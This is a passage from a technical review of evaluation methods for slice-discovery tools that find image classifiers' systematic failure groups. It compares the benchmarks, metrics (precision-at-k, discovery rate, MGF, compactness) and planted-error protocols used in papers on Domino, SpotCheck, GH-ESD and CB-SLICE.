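The papers on GEORGE and Domino compared the groups that methods reported with blind spots that researchers had planted or documented earlier. Since these blind spots have names, a method can't score well by reporting an arbitrary collection of mistakes. However, the list of known blind spots is almost never complete.

Suppose a method returns ten groups, and two of them match the two planted errors. The other eight could be false alarms or real blind spots that nobody planted. If a benchmark ignores them, a method can report any number of false alarms without penalty, but if it counts them as wrong, a method loses points for finding real blind spots. When Plumb and colleagues planted errors in models trained on ordinary photographs, they could measure how many of these a method found, but not its false discovery rate. They point out that nobody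 can realistically list and check every coherent subset of a real dataset.

Konforti and colleagues faced the same limit. They planted two errors in their digit-adding task, and CB-SLICE also returned a group in which the model misread a 3 as a 2. This seems to be a real error, but the team had no known blind spot to compare it with, so they could only inspect such groups by eye.

Zhang and colleagues tried to complete the list by editing the model's predictions. Their benchmark, GESD, contains more than 12,000 images and the pooled errors of several models. Three researchers studied the errors and described 21 kinds of failure in object detection and 21 in segmentation (tracing an object's outline). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these descriptions. When an object fitted none of them, the team replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer.

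After this step, no errors remain outside the list, so false alarms can be counted. But the edited predictions no longer come from any real model, and the task is probably easier, because a method doesn't have to separate systematic errors from scattered ones. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 reported groups matched a listed failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. GH-ESD had also used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write its descriptions, which may have helped it.

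### What differs from paper to paper

Papers that compare the groups a method finds with known blind spots still design their experiments differently, starting with the data. Plumb and colleagues ran every method on a held-out test set. Konforti and colleagues used validation images, and they resampled the Waterbirds images to match the training data, where birds in the wrong setting are rare. Only 44 of their 3,696 images show waterbirds on land. The official validation set is balanced, so waterbirds on land are much easier to find there.

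A method's score can change considerably with the share of the data that the blind spot makes up. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use radiologists' reports and scanner records as well as chest X-rays. In most of the paper's tests, the blind spot made up 20% of the images. When this share was raised to 30% in a test with incorrect training labels, precision improved for every embedding tested.

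Some methods are also given only part of the data. Plumb and colleagues gave every method the images of a single class. In the experiments by Konforti and colleagues, CB-SLICE searched only the mistakes, while its rivals searched the correctly classified images as well. By a rough calculation from the published accuracies, birds in the wrong setting make up about 5% of all the validation images but almost half of the mistakes for one of the Waterbirds models. CB-SLICE therefore had a much easier task, and Konforti and colleagues suggest that working only on mistakes is a likely reason it did better. When Liu and colleagues restricted clustering to the mistakes within each class in a single preliminary trial, precision more than doubled for all but one of their embeddings. It would be useful to know how Domino or even a basic clustering algorithm would do on the Waterbirds mistakes alone.

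Papers also set different limits on how many groups a method can return, and extra groups give it more chances of a match. Plumb and colleagues allowed ten groups. Liu and colleagues allowed five and reported the precision of the best one, which a user couldn't identify without already knowing the answer.

Results also depend on which model is tested. Chen and colleagues compared the tenth of slices on which each model did worst. These slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by only 31% among three image classifiers. Methods tested on different classifiers may therefore have largely different errors to find. Changing the embedding can also change the score, which rose from 0.62 to 0.91 in one test by Liu and colleagues.

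Results can also depend on how each method's settings are chosen. Plumb and colleagues tuned all the methods on 20 extra test configurations whose blind spots they knew. This treats the methods equally, but a developer with an ordinary model doesn't know its blind spots and so can't tune this way. Zhang and colleagues tested a different setting, the language model behind HiBug2. HiBug2 scored 0.63 both with GPT-5.2 and with the model that GH-ESD used, so the choice of language model probably doesn't explain GH-ESD's lead.

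Finally, a method may return a set of images, a ranked list or a sentence, and a score for one type of output is weak evidence about the quality of another. One of the failures listed in GESD is that detectors miss people inside cars. GH-ESD's best match was a group described as "out of focus person", with a precision-at-10 of 0.9. Nine of the group's top ten images were therefore correct, but a user who read only the description would look for blurred people instead of people inside cars.

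### Three recent protocols

These differences persist in current work. Chen and colleagues write that they "cannot find a standardized evaluation process" for such methods, and that studies often build their own datasets and make only limited comparisons. They give two reasons. First, some methods label the images before clustering them and others cluster first, so it is hard to find a suitable method to compare against at each step. Second, error slices have no agreed ground truth, since people may describe the same images in very different ways.

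Their own evaluation of HiBug2 has little in common with the later ones of GH-ESD and CB-SLICE:

| | HiBug2 (2025) | GH-ESD (2025) | CB-SLICE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Five kinds of bear, human poses, driving scenes | GESD, Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour), NICO++ | Waterbirds, CelebA (sex), MetaShift, sums of two digits |
| Known blind spots | None | 42 in GESD, plus those of the other datasets | Two in each dataset |
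| Rivals | HiBug, random selection | HiBug, HiBug2 and FACTS on GESD; seven methods, including Domino, elsewhere | Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2, Spotlight, k-means |
| Number of groups | No limit; all three-tag slices at least 0.2 below overall performance | No limit; 102 for detection in GESD | Most rivals: Silhouette score, from 2 to 20. HiBug2: its own search. CB-SLICE: a separate rule, giving 7 to 16 |
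| Main score | Accuracy of the bear classifier after retraining | Precision-at-10 on GESD (detection) | Precision-at-10 |
| Result | 0.839, against 0.832 for HiBug and 0.817 for random selection | 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, 0.31 for HiBug and 0.28 for FACTS | 0.78 to 1.00, against 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino and 0.20 to 0.60 for HiBug2 |

HiBug2's main result measures how much its slices help to repair a model, so it can't be compared with a precision score. The number of slices it finds, which runs into the thousands, can't be compared with one either. When Chen and colleagues retrained a classifier on images from one slice, its accuracy on overlapping slices also rose, from 0.840 to 0.862. They conclude that different slices aren't necessarily different faults.

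GH-ESD and CB-SLICE use the same score and two datasets with the same names, but their experiments differ. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, Zhang and colleagues used a model that recognises blond hair, and list Domino at 0.90. Konforti and colleagues used models that predict a person's sex, and Domino scored between 0.61 and 0.64. They name two blind spots, blond men and women with heavy make-up, but their accuracy figures divide women by lipstick, and the worse results are for women without it. Their ordinary network, which has no concept layer, was still more than 95% accurate on both blond men and women without lipstick, so it had no blind spot in either group by the 10-point rule that Domino's designers used.

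The gap between 1.00 and 0.53 on Waterbirds has several possible causes, which cannot be separated because the studies differ in so many ways. Zhang and colleagues copied the scores of competing methods on the older image datasets from the original papers, so they did not run Domino and GH-ESD side by side on the same predictions. Konforti and colleagues ran Domino themselves, on data where the blind spots were rare. They also used the Silhouette score, which does not take errors into account, to choose the number of groups. On Waterbirds this gave Domino four groups instead of its usual 25, while CB-SLICE had ten.

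Researchers often have to modify competing methods before testing them, and the changes can improve or worsen those methods' results. FACTS, a 2023 method that exaggerates a model's biases before clustering, works on whole images. To run it on GESD, Zhang and colleagues marked an image as wrong if the detector had made any mistake in it. This labelling makes the cause of a mistake harder to find in a crowded scene.

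Konforti and colleagues altered HiBug2 in three ways. They gave it the true concept labels instead of tags from a language model, which probably helped. They had it search all classes together, because searching each class separately produced groups too small to score. They also replaced the original 0.2 threshold with a much looser rule that kept any combination with below-average accuracy. The two papers therefore tested noticeably different versions of HiBug2, which came a fairly close second to GH-ESD in one and trailed CB-SLICE badly in the other.

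### Can one test serve every method?

Methods with different inputs and purposes can't always share one test. CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, and Domino in its standard form can't analyse an object detector. A test of both would have to use a classifier trained with concept labels, which few developers have.

The methods also serve different purposes. Konforti and colleagues prefer several small groups, each with one cause, to one group that covers a whole blind spot, because a model may fail on different blond men for different reasons. Plumb and colleagues want the reported groups to cover the whole blind spot together. If a model fails on all zebras but the user sees only zebras with people, the user's conclusion will be too narrow. A developer looking for one fault to fix and a regulator who needs a full list could reasonably choose different methods.

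But this reply justifies only some of the differences, since researchers could standardize many of them. They can run every method on the same saved predictions, search one set of examples and score on another, and agree on how large a drop in performance counts as a blind spot. They can cap the number of groups, or perhaps the number of images a person has to inspect, which would make it fairer to compare HiBug2's thousands of slices with Spotlight's few regions. They can give each method the same number of tuning attempts, on separate configurations. They can run methods that accept any embedding once with a shared embedding and again with the one each method's designers recommend.

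A common protocol can't equalise the information that methods need by design, such as concept labels, access to a network's internal layers or a language model's knowledge of common failures. Giving every method the same information changes the competing methods, as happened with HiBug2. At best, a protocol can compare methods that have the same access, and list the extra inputs when comparing methods that don't.

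Some methods describe an error in a sentence, while others return a ranked list of images. Comparing them requires converting one kind of output into the other. Zhang and colleagues did this by having a language model match descriptions, and Yu and colleagues did it by training a small network to extend a set of images to new data. Any mistakes in the conversion then raise or lower the method's score.

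## What do the evaluation scores measure, and what do they miss?

Most scores for image methods compare the groups of images a method reports with blind spots that researchers already know about. Some scores take the whole group into account, while others use only its first few images. Some fall when a method misses part of a blind spot, and a few fall when it reports false alarms. The same output can therefore do perfectly on one score and only moderately well on another.

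Suppose, for example, that a classifier has exactly two blind spots: 100 photographs of zebras and 40 photographs of elephants with people. A discovery method reports three groups:

| Reported group | Contents | Share from one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| *R*₁ | 50 zebras | 100% |
| *R*₂ | 40 other zebras and 5 unrelated images | 89% |
| *R*₃ | 15 elephants with people and 15 unrelated images | 50% |

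Altogether, the method has found 90 of the 100 zebra photographs but only 15 of the 40 elephant photographs.

### The first ten images

Eyuboglu and colleagues scored Domino by precision-at-10, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most common measure in papers on discovery methods. *FACTS* (2023), which introduced the method of the same name, gives the general formula. For a blind spot *B* and a reported group *R*,

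*Pₖ*(*B*, *R*) = (number of images from *B* among the first *k* in *R*) / *k*.

The calculation pairs each blind spot with the group that matches it best, then averages over all *m* blind spots:

precision-at-*k* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *Pₖ*(*Bᵢ*, *Rⱼ*).

In the example, precision-at-10 is a perfect 1 if the top ten images in each group are correct. This is possible even for *R*₃, which contains 15 correct images. If the method ranked the images in *R*₃ at random, about five of its top ten would be correct and the overall score would be about 0.75.

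This score has practical advantages. As *FACTS* points out, ten images are few enough to show to a developer, and if nearly all are correct, they probably represent the failure well. The score also doesn't need a pass mark, and researchers can calculate it for known blind spots even if the model has others.

The choice of *k*, the number of images a user looks at, can affect the comparison. On the GESD benchmark of object-detection failures, Zhang and colleagues report nearly equal precision-at-5 for their own method, GH-ESD (0.78), and HiBug2 (0.77) when both used the same language model. At *k* = 20, GH-ESD had a clear lead, with 0.66 to HiBug2's 0.52.

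Raising *k* also brings the score closer to a measure of recall, the share of a blind spot that a method finds. When *k* equals the number of images in the blind spot, precision and recall are the same, because both divide the number of correct images by *k*. *FACTS* reports that its precision on Waterbirds stayed fairly stable as *k* rose to 642, the size of each blind spot. This suggests the method found much of each blind spot and not only ten easy examples.

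Average precision combines many values of *k*. It adds up the precision at each position where a correct image appears, then divides the sum by the size of the blind spot. If the correct images come first in every group and only images in a group count as found, average precision is 50/100 for the zebras, using *R*₁, and 15/40 for the elephants. The mean is 0.44, although precision-at-10 is 1.

A more serious limitation is that the score doesn't penalize false alarms. Each blind spot needs only one good match, so the method in the example could add 1,000 random groups and still have a precision-at-10 of 1. Extra groups can even raise a score by luck. Suppose a blind spot makes up 20% of the images and a method returns groups of images chosen at random. A single group averages a precision-at-10 of 0.2, but the best of 36 groups, the number FACTS forms in each class, averages about 0.49. Luck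 matters much less for rare blind spots. If the blind spot makes up 1% of the images, the best of 36 random groups averages about 0.11.

Results on GESD show how much precision-at-*k* can miss. A language model judged that most of HiBug2's groups matched none of the listed failures and most of GH-ESD's matched one, yet the two methods' precision-at-10 differed by only 0.10. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that precision-at-*k* doesn't measure whether a method's descriptions are right, so they also report the descriptions' recall, which is the share of listed failures they matched. Recall was 90% for GH-ESD and 71% for HiBug2.

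Groups with the same precision may also differ in how much they help repair a model. On CelebA, Zhang and colleagues list a precision-at-10 of 0.90 for both Domino and FACTS. When they retrained part of a classifier using each method's groups, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 0.827 with Domino's and 0.600 with FACTS's. They took the precision scores from earlier papers, so those scores may describe different groups from the ones used for retraining. Still, the difference in accuracy is large enough to make precision-at-10 a doubtful guide to how useful a group will be.

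### Precision and recall over whole groups

Plumb and colleagues use scores that take every image in a group into account. They designed them for SpotCheck, an evaluation framework that trains models on synthetic images so that researchers know all of each model's blind spots. The first score, blind-spot precision, is the share of a reported group that comes from a given blind spot:

BP(*R*, *B*) = |*R* ∩ *B*| / |*R*|,

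where |*R*| is the number of images in the group and *R* ∩ *B* is the set of images that the group and the blind spot share. A group belongs to a blind spot if this precision is at least a threshold λₚ.

Blind-spot recall pools all the groups that belong to the same blind spot. If *U* is the set of images in any of those groups, then

BR(*B*) = |*U* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|.

The reported groups cover the blind spot if this recall is at least a second threshold, λᵣ. Two summary scores follow:

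discovery rate = (number of blind spots covered) / (number of blind spots)

false discovery rate = (number of reported groups that belong to no blind spot) / (number of reported groups).

With both thresholds at 0.8, *R*₁ and *R*₂ belong to the zebra blind spot. Together they contain 90 of its 100 images, so they cover it. *R*₃ has a precision of 0.5, so it belongs to neither blind spot. Its 15 correct images do not count toward recall, which is 0 for elephants with people. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

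Other thresholds give different results for exactly the same groups:

| Precision threshold | Recall threshold | Zebra recall | Elephant recall | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |

If the top ten images in each group are correct, precision-at-10 is 1 in every row.

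Plumb and colleagues set both thresholds at 0.8 for synthetic images and at 0.5 for photographs, where discovery is harder. A discovery rate of 0.5 on photographs therefore reflects a lower standard than the same rate on synthetic images. The team chose a high precision threshold for synthetic images to limit how much noise a user has to look through. When a blind spot is rare, a group can easily do better than chance and still consist mostly of unrelated images, so accepting every group that beats chance would be too lenient. In the published results for GEORGE, as few as one in seven images in a reported group came from the true blind spot.

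With any fixed threshold, a small change in the images can cause a large change in the scores. If *R*₂ contained 11 unrelated images instead of 5, its precision would be 40/51, or about 0.78, so it would no longer belong to the zebra blind spot at a threshold of 0.8. Zebra recall would drop from 0.9 to 0.5, and the discovery rate from 1/2 to 0. Averaging over many test configurations reduces this effect, but a discovery rate from only a few models could depend on a handful of images.

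Plumb and colleagues deliberately let methods return more groups than necessary, so SpotCheck's false discovery rate counts only the top-ranked groups needed to reach the discovery rate. If the method in the example ranked its two zebra groups first, *R*₃ would drop out of the calculation and the false discovery rate would be 0 instead of 1/3. The calculation also excludes any configuration in which a method covered no blind spots, so a method that often finds nothing is scored on fewer, and probably easier, configurations.

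A low discovery rate can have several causes. A single group of all 100 zebras and all 40 elephants with people would contain no unrelated images. But its precision would be 0.71 for the zebras and 0.29 for the elephants, so at a threshold of 0.8 it would belong to neither blind spot. To separate such cases, Plumb and colleagues sort the images of each blind spot that a method failed to cover into four categories:

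- images that the method didn't return
- images in a group that belongs to the blind spot
- images in a group that merges several blind spots
- images in a group with too many unrelated images.

With both thresholds at 0.8, the method in the example never returned 25 of the 40 elephant photographs and put the other 15 in a group with too many unrelated images.

A correct answer can score zero when the failures can be divided up in more than one way. Suppose a model fails on every image that contains a circle or stripes, and that each feature independently appears in half of the images. A benchmark might list the blind spots as "circles" and "stripes without circles", while a method returns "circles without stripes" and "stripes". The two lists cover exactly the same images. But half of the striped images contain circles, so the "stripes" group has a precision of only 0.5 for either blind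 spot. The "circles without stripes" group is precise but covers only half of the images with circles. The discovery rate is therefore 0 at thresholds of 0.8, but 1 at thresholds of 0.5.

SpotCheck avoids this problem by requiring any two blind spots to have different values for at least two of the same features. When Plumb and colleagues tested animal detection on photographs, they dropped images that showed two kinds of animal. But blind spots that nobody planted may well overlap, and researchers could reasonably divide them up in different ways.

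None of these scores measures whether the classifier makes mistakes on the reported images. If it fails on 60 of the 100 zebras, the 40 zebras in *R*₂ could be exactly the ones it gets right, and the group would still belong to the blind spot. This matters little in SpotCheck's synthetic tests, where the models have near-zero accuracy throughout each blind spot. But the tests on photographs required only a 20-point gap in performance, so a blind spot could include many images that the model classifies correctly.

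### Does it matter how much of a blind spot a method finds?

Plumb and colleagues included recall because a group of images with high precision can still mislead a user. They cite examples from Eyuboglu and colleagues in which the true blind spots were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people. The top images Domino returned showed men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. A user might conclude that the model is biased by gender, although gender did not define any of the blind spots.

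Eyuboglu and colleagues chose these examples at random from cases where precision-at-25 was above 0.8, so high precision did not rule out a misleading impression. However, Domino's five best descriptions for each case also had to include the exact name of the blind spot, so a user who read them as well as looking at the pictures would have had a better chance of noticing the smiles.

Measuring recall reveals this problem only if the threshold is high enough. Suppose the blind spot is the smiling people in a dataset, 60% of whom are women, and a method returns all the smiling women and nobody else. That group has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. It would not count as covering the blind spot at a recall threshold of 0.8, but it would at 0.5, the threshold that Plumb and colleagues used for photographs.

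The team lets several groups cover a blind spot together because a user can combine them. A user who sees one group of zebras with people and another of zebras without people can conclude that the model has trouble with zebras. The best single group contains only half of the zebras, so the discovery rate at thresholds of 0.8 would be 0 if groups could not be combined. In a real example, one blind spot was ties in photographs without people. It included some cats wearing ties, which lay apart from the other images in the model's embedding, so a clustering method would probably return them as a separate group. A score that required one group to cover the whole blind spot would penalise the method for this.

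Pooling assumes that the user will notice which groups belong together. This seems reasonable with the limit of ten groups that Plumb and colleagues set. Without a limit, a method could return 90 of 100 zebras in 90 groups of one and have perfect precision and a recall of 0.9, which few users would find helpful.

Zhang and colleagues prefer precision-at-*k* partly because methods and benchmarks may describe the same failure at different levels of detail. One reported group may contain several listed failures, or several reported groups may each contain part of one listed failure. Recall then depends on the rule for matching groups to failures. In the zebra example, recall for zebras is 0.5 or 0.9 depending on whether groups can be combined, and recall for elephants is 0 or 0.375 depending on the precision threshold.

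But precision-at-*k* doesn't treat all levels of detail equally either. If the true blind spot is zebras, a narrower group, such as zebras with people, can have perfect precision, while a broader group, such as all striped animals, loses precision if its top images include tigers. Using precision alone therefore favours methods that return narrow groups. Zhang and colleagues give a good reason to state the matching rule, and perhaps to report recall under several rules, but a weaker reason to leave recall out.

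Konforti and colleagues defend narrow groups directly. They use a score called matched ground-truth group frequency (MGF), which pairs each blind spot with the group that has the highest precision-at-10, then measures what share of that whole group comes from the blind spot:

MGF = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*R*₍ᵢ₎ ∩ *Bᵢ*| / |*R*₍ᵢ₎|,

where *R*₍ᵢ₎ is the group paired with blind spot *Bᵢ*. The name might suggest recall, but the formula divides by the size of the reported group, so this is precision over the whole group. In the example, *R*₁ and *R*₂ tie for the zebras if their top ten images are all correct. MGF is 0.75 if the tie goes to *R*₁ and 0.69 if it goes to *R*₂. The 10 missing zebras and 25 missing elephant photographs have no effect.

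Konforti and colleagues considered and rejected a score called completeness, which is highest when all the images from a blind spot are in one group, because a large group can hide separate causes. They accept that MGF may favour many small groups and see this as desirable. Pooled recall would address much of their concern, since it allows several small groups as long as they cover the blind spot together. It would still penalise a method that found only part of a blind spot, which seems right if the aim is to know where the model fails.

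A method can score well on precision-at-10 but poorly on MGF. On one of the Waterbirds models, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.72, close to CB-SLICE's 0.78, but its MGF was 0.17, compared with 0.70 for CB-SLICE. Most of the top 10 images in Domino's groups were correct, but most of the images in the full groups were not.

Much of that gap may come from the design of the test. CB-SLICE grouped only the model's mistakes, where images from the blind spots are far more common, so even random groups of mistakes would have a higher MGF than random groups drawn from all the images.

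### Can compactness stand in for coherence?

All the scores so far need a list of known blind spots. Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness as a measure of coherence that needs no such list. It uses the same links between neighbouring images as their method, MCSD. The compactness of a group *R* is

MC(*R*) = (1/|*R*|) Σᵢ Σⱼ *qᵢⱼ*,

where both sums run over the images in the group, and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. With ten neighbours for each image, compactness is the average number of an image's ten neighbours that are also in the group, so it ranges from 0 to 10.

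Compactness depends heavily on group size. The whole dataset always has a compactness of 10, whether or not its images have anything in common. Suppose the 100 zebras form a tight cluster, so that all of a zebra's nearest neighbours are zebras. A group of all 100 then has a compactness of 10 and a random half has a compactness of about 5, even though both groups fit the description "zebras" equally well. Yu and colleagues therefore take the same number of top-ranked images from each method before comparing them.

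To test whether compactness reflects meaning, the team measured it on groups of CelebA photographs that people can easily name. They expected it to rise as the description became more specific. Averaged over 20 random samples of 150 images per group, compactness was 0.07 for all faces, 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women, and it also rose at all the other steps they tested. Variance, which measures how widely the embeddings spread around their average, was less reliable. It should fall as a group becomes more specific, but it rose from 36.2 for all blond people to 39.6 for blond men.

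This supports compactness over variance, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because compactness rises whenever neighbouring images share hair colour or sex more often than by chance. The values also depend on how rare a group is, even when the samples are the same size. A sample of 150 is 7.5% of a group of 2,000 but 1.5% of a group of 10,000. If every image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same group as the image, compactness would be about 0.75 for the smaller group and 0.15 for the larger one. A higher value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a group has a clearer meaning.

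Compactness also can't detect some incoherent groups. Suppose the zebras form one tight cluster and the elephants with people form another. A group that merges the two has a compactness of 10, because every image's neighbours are in the group. The formula counts only links between near neighbours, so the distance between the clusters doesn't affect the score. This helps with the cats wearing ties, which can lie far from other ties without lowering the score much if there are enough cats to be one another's neighbours. But it also means that an accidental merger of two blind spots can score the same as a coherent blind spot with two parts.

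Yu and colleagues also checked whether compactness ranks methods in the same order as precision, using dcbench, a public collection of 886 test configurations with known blind spots. For two of its three types of blind spot, the methods ranked in the order MCSD, Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot on both scores. For the third type, in which the model relies on a misleading correlation, Domino was ahead of Spotlight on precision but behind it on compactness. The overall agreement is encouraging, but four methods are too few to show that compactness could replace precision.

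One of the four, MCSD, was also bound to score well on compactness, because it chooses its groups by maximising a combination of loss and compactness. Its high score shows that the optimisation worked, but is weak evidence that people would find its groups more coherent than Domino's. The choice of embedding may also favour some methods. If the links come from CLIP, as they normally do in MCSD, Domino has an advantage over Spotlight and PlaneSpot because it clusters CLIP embeddings, while they use the tested model's own embedding. MCSD also had the highest precision for all three types of blind spot, which is better evidence for it because it doesn't use the known blind spots to choose its groups.

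The slice informativeness score from Konforti and colleagues, which also needs no known blind spots, has a similar problem. CB-SLICE uses the score to rank its groups, and part of it depends on how closely the images' concept scores resemble the group's average. CB-SLICE clusters images by these same concept scores, so that part should be high almost by design. Konforti and colleagues also use the score to compare versions of CB-SLICE, but they report precision-at-10 and MGF in those comparisons as well.

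Compactness may be most useful for choosing which groups to look at first. When Yu and colleagues sampled photographs from the groups that MCSD and Domino returned for blond people, all of those from MCSD's more compact group showed men, compared with just over half of those from Domino's. But even a group with an obvious common feature may not reveal the cause of the errors. In a user study by Johnson and colleagues, the number of images that matched a person's description of a group was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct about the model. On chest X-rays of ill patients, MCSD returned a group on which the model's accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 45.5% for all ill patients. The images sampled from that group were all frontal views, but a user would need to measure the model's accuracy on all frontal X-rays of ill patients before blaming the angle.

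## What did tests on altered real datasets show?

Researchers can test discovery methods on models with known blind spots, but few public datasets come with such models. When Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino in 2022, they altered real datasets so that models trained on them would tend to fail on a chosen group, creating 1,235 test configurations. Earlier teams had mostly judged methods by looking at the reported groups, or had used artificial images or only a few tasks.

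Domino found the planted errors in 36% of the configurations, and no earlier method found them in more than 23%. The detailed results support parts of Domino's design, but a very simple baseline did better than Domino on the most common type of planted error.

### How to plant an error

The tests started with four datasets that record more than the label a model has to predict. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with labels for 40 attributes such as bangs or a moustache. ImageNet sorts 1.2 million images into 1,000 classes within a hierarchy, so a jeep also counts as a car. The other two datasets were 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and a set of 12-second EEG recordings, which trace the brain's electrical activity and can reveal seizures. Any group defined by one of the extra labels already has a name, so it is coherent.

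In a worked example, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a necktie detector on 30,000 CelebA photographs, chosen so that people with neckties usually wore glasses and people without neckties usually didn't. The correlation between the two attributes was 0.8, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always go together. The model correctly found no necktie on 99.1% of the people without one, but on only 51.9% of those without a necktie who wore glasses.

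To produce a chosen correlation α, the team calculates how many photographs of each kind to keep. Suppose the final dataset will have *n* photographs, a share *p* of them with neckties and a share *q* with glasses. Ignoring a correction that is tiny for large datasets, the number with both should be

*n* × (*pq* + α√(*p*(1 − *p*)) √(*q*(1 − *q*))).

Suppose half of 10,000 photographs have neckties and half have glasses. A correlation of 0.8 then requires 4,500 photographs with both, 4,500 with neither, 500 with only a necktie, and 500 with only glasses. A model meant to detect neckties could get 90% of these photographs right by looking only for glasses, but it would fail on all 1,000 that have only one of the two. (The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the square roots, which is probably a misprint, because without them the correlation here would be only 0.2.)

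The team surveyed published failures of real models, then planted three causes of error in the datasets. The first is a misleading correlation. Melanoma detectors, for example, have relied on the ink marks that dermatologists draw near suspicious lesions. The second is rarity, because a model can ignore a very small subclass with little effect on its training loss. Speech recognition systems made more errors on African American speakers, and researchers found that these speakers were underrepresented in the training data. The third is wrong labels that cluster in one subclass. Annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or may mislabel street signs from another country.

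| Planted cause | Change to the data | Strength (α) | Natural images | Chest X-rays | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | Keep few examples of one subclass | 1–10% of its class | 177 | 15 | 10 |
| Misleading correlation | Sample so that the label tends to occur with another attribute | Correlation of 0.2–0.8 | 520 | 176 | 10 |
| Noisy labels | Make some labels in one subclass wrong | 1–30% of its labels | 287 | 30 | 10 |
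| Total | | | 984 | 221 | 30 |

The team trained a separate network on each altered dataset. For images, they used a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard classifier. They counted the result as a valid configuration only if the planted group met their 10-point rule.

### Fitting and scoring a method

A discovery method first receives the trained model and a validation set that has labels for the task but not for the planted group. In the necktie example, the set would have labels for neckties but not for glasses. The method uses these data to learn rules for assigning images to groups.

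The team then applies the rules to a separate test set, scoring each image between 0 and 1 for each reported group. They calculate precision-at-10 from the ten highest-scoring images in the best-matching group.

In the necktie example, all of Domino's top ten images showed people with glasses and no necktie. The example illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence about Domino, because here the team fitted and scored it on the same validation images. They also used an error weight of 20 instead of the paper's 10, and 30 initial groups instead of 25.

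### Trained models and simulated predictions

A trained model can have blind spots that nobody planted. The necktie detector, for example, might also mistake scarves for neckties. A method that can return only a few groups may return real errors like this and miss the planted one, and the benchmark counts that as a failure.

To deal with this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues built another 1,603 configurations with simulated predictions. A program draws each prediction at random instead of running a model on the data. The probabilities depend only on the true label and on whether the example belongs to the planted group. Inside the group, the simulated predictions are right 40% of the time. Outside it, they are right 75% of the time for natural images and 80% for X-rays and EEG recordings. The errors outside the group are random, so they are unlikely to form another coherent blind spot.

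A method still cannot find the blind spot just by collecting errors. If 500 of 10,000 photographs belong to the planted group, the simulation produces about 300 errors inside the group and 2,375 outside it, so only 11% of the errors are in the blind spot.

The extra control makes these tests less realistic. Every image in the group has the same chance of an error, so the blind spot matches the named attribute exactly. A real necktie detector might fail on people with thick frames but work well on people with thin ones. The accuracy gap is also 35 or 40 points, whereas a trained model needed a gap of only 10 to qualify. Simulated predictions also have no internal layers, so researchers can't use them to test a method that relies on the model's own embedding, as Spotlight and GEORGE normally do.

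Methods often scored higher on simulated predictions than on trained models. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected this because the gaps were larger and unlabelled blind spots were unlikely to interfere. A score on simulated predictions therefore probably overstates how well a method would do on a real model.

### Does an embedding trained with text help?

The team tested Domino's parts separately. To measure the effect of the embedding, they kept Domino's clustering step the same and changed only the embedding that went into it. With simulated predictions, embeddings from networks that had learned from paired text did best on all three kinds of data:

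| Data | Trained with text | Alternative | Difference in precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | CLIP, 0.570 | BiT, about 0.48 | 9 points |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT, 0.765 | BiT, 0.695 | 7 points |
| EEG | Network trained with neurologists' reports, 0.697 | Seizure classifier, 0.532 | 17 points |

BiT is a network trained on ordinary pictures without text, while the team trained ConVIRT on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Those X-rays came from the same hospital collection as the test images, but from different patients. ConVIRT may therefore have done better on the X-ray test because of the reports or simply because it had seen X-rays. The EEG result comes from only 30 configurations, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

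For natural images, the team also tried an untrained network with random weights. Its precision was about 0.34, which is 23 points below CLIP's. Even an untrained network's output reflects some differences in colour and layout, and the clustering step also uses the labels and predictions. A precision of 0.3 on these tests is therefore not impressive.

CLIP lost its advantage on trained models, which are closer to what a developer would face: Eyuboglu and colleagues found no difference between CLIP and BiT on natural images. Both scored nearly 15 points higher than the tested model's own embedding. These results give good support for using an outside network on natural images, but not for requiring one that learned from text. Domino would still need CLIP to describe the groups in words.

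It is unclear why the two kinds of test disagree. One possible explanation is that the simulated errors follow a named attribute exactly, and CLIP is good at separating images by such attributes. A trained model's errors may depend more on visual details that BiT represents as well as CLIP does. The team did not test this explanation.

Stanford AI Lab's summary puts the advantage of embeddings trained with text at 9 points or more, but doesn't mention the tie on trained models or the smaller gap on X-rays. Someone who read only the summary would have too much confidence in CLIP.

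The model's own embedding did much better when the planted cause was a correlation. On natural images its performance was much closer to CLIP's, and on chest X-rays it was competitive with the embeddings trained on reports. This makes sense because a model probably represents any cue it relies on, but has no such reason to represent a rare subclass separately. The best embedding may therefore depend on why the model fails, which a developer usually doesn't know before running the method.

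### A baseline that ignores the images

To test the clustering step, the team kept the text-trained embeddings fixed and compared five algorithms. Three came from earlier methods: GEORGE, Spotlight and MultiAccuracy. MultiAccuracy repeatedly fits a linear rule that predicts the model's errors from the embedding. The fourth was Domino's mixture model. The fifth, ConfusionSDM, was a baseline that doesn't use the embedding and instead sorts examples into the cells of the confusion matrix, the table that compares true labels with predicted ones. For a necktie detector, this gives four groups: correctly detected neckties, missed neckties, false alarms, and people correctly classified as having no necktie.

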